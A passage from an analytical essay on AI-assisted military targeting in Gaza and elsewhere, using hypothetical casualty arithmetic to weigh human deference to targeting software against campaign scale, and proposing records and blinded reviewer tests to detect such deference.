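Suppose a force makes 1,500 attacks in 30 days, or 50 a day, the rate that Kochavi's figures imply for the Gospel. Deference to the software leads the force to hit the wrong target in 75 of them (5 per cent), killing four civilians each time. The other 1,425 attacks are lawful and kill two civilians each.

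| | Attacks | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved through deference | 75 | 300 |
| Lawful attacks | 1,425 | 2,850 |
| Total | 1,500 | 3,150 |

Perfect checking would prevent 300 of the 3,150 deaths, fewer than one in ten. Halving the number of attacks would prevent about 1,575, even if the checking did not improve. Other numbers could reverse this result. For example, if 40 per cent of the targets were wrong because of deference, the mistaken attacks would kill more people than the lawful ones.

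The calculation leaves out the possible benefits of destroying more lawful targets, which may end a war sooner or stop rockets from killing the attacker's own civilians. Software is also not solely responsible for a larger bombing campaign, because a government has to want more strikes and have enough bombs for them. But the Israeli air force ran short of targets in Gaza in both 2014 and 2021, which suggests that the slow work of finding them had limited its bombing, and the Gospel helped to remove that limit.

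The number of targets also affects how well each one can be checked. If a staff of the same size receives ten times as many recommendations, each recommendation gets a tenth of the attention. A force that wants more names from a ranked list has to accept names with lower scores, which are more likely to be wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that technology can limit or increase civilian deaths at several stages of targeting, depending on what a force uses it to achieve.

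### Records that could identify deference

A bad strike has at least four possible explanations. The reviewer may have deferred to the software, received bad data, followed permissive rules or had too little time. Several can be true at once, as they may have been in Minab, but each would leave a different pattern in a complete set of records.

| Explanation | What the records would probably show |
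|---|---|
| Deference | The reviewer had time and could see contrary evidence, but approved the target |
| Bad data | The reviewer opened the file, and everything in it supported the target |
| Permissive rules | Orders allowed approval without examining the evidence, or accepted a known error rate |
| Haste | The same reviewers caught fewer errors when they had less time for each target |

Review time is the easiest of these to record. The record should show the time for each recommendation, because an average can hide very short reviews. An officer who spends ten minutes on one target and ten seconds on each of the next nine averages more than a minute per target.

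Rejection rates are more informative when the investigator knows how accurate the software is. If about 10 per cent of its recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 per cent, they catch at most about one error in ten. But a rejection rate of 10 per cent would not prove that they were doing well, since they might have rejected correct recommendations and approved wrong ones. The force therefore also needs to record which errors reviewers caught and how they noticed them. If an analyst stopped a strike because she saw a playground in the image, that would be the best evidence that people were checking, but it would never appear in an assessment of civilian harm.

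An investigator also needs to know where the software was used. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. If such a label stayed with each fact into the target folder, Centcom could answer the question Airwars asked about al-Rawi.

The most important record is the output as the reviewer saw it. Databases and software change after a strike, as Maven did after Minab, so a later search may produce a different screen. At the moment of approval, the force would have to save the recommendation, its score, the images, any warnings and the software version. *JUSTICE* warns that systems which cannot explain their outputs may hinder investigations. A saved screen would show what the officer could have noticed, though not why the software chose the target.

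It would also make a direct test possible. Investigators could mix the saved file with others that had turned out to be correct and give them to fresh reviewers who did not know which was which. Some reviewers would see the software's recommendation and others only the evidence, and in each group some would have 20 seconds and others 20 minutes. If nearly everyone approved the bad target even with 20 minutes and no recommendation, the data were at fault. If most reviewers with 20 minutes rejected it but most with 20 seconds approved it, haste would be the likelier cause. If reviewers who saw the recommendation approved the target far more often than those who had the same time and evidence but no recommendation, that would be good evidence of deference to the software.
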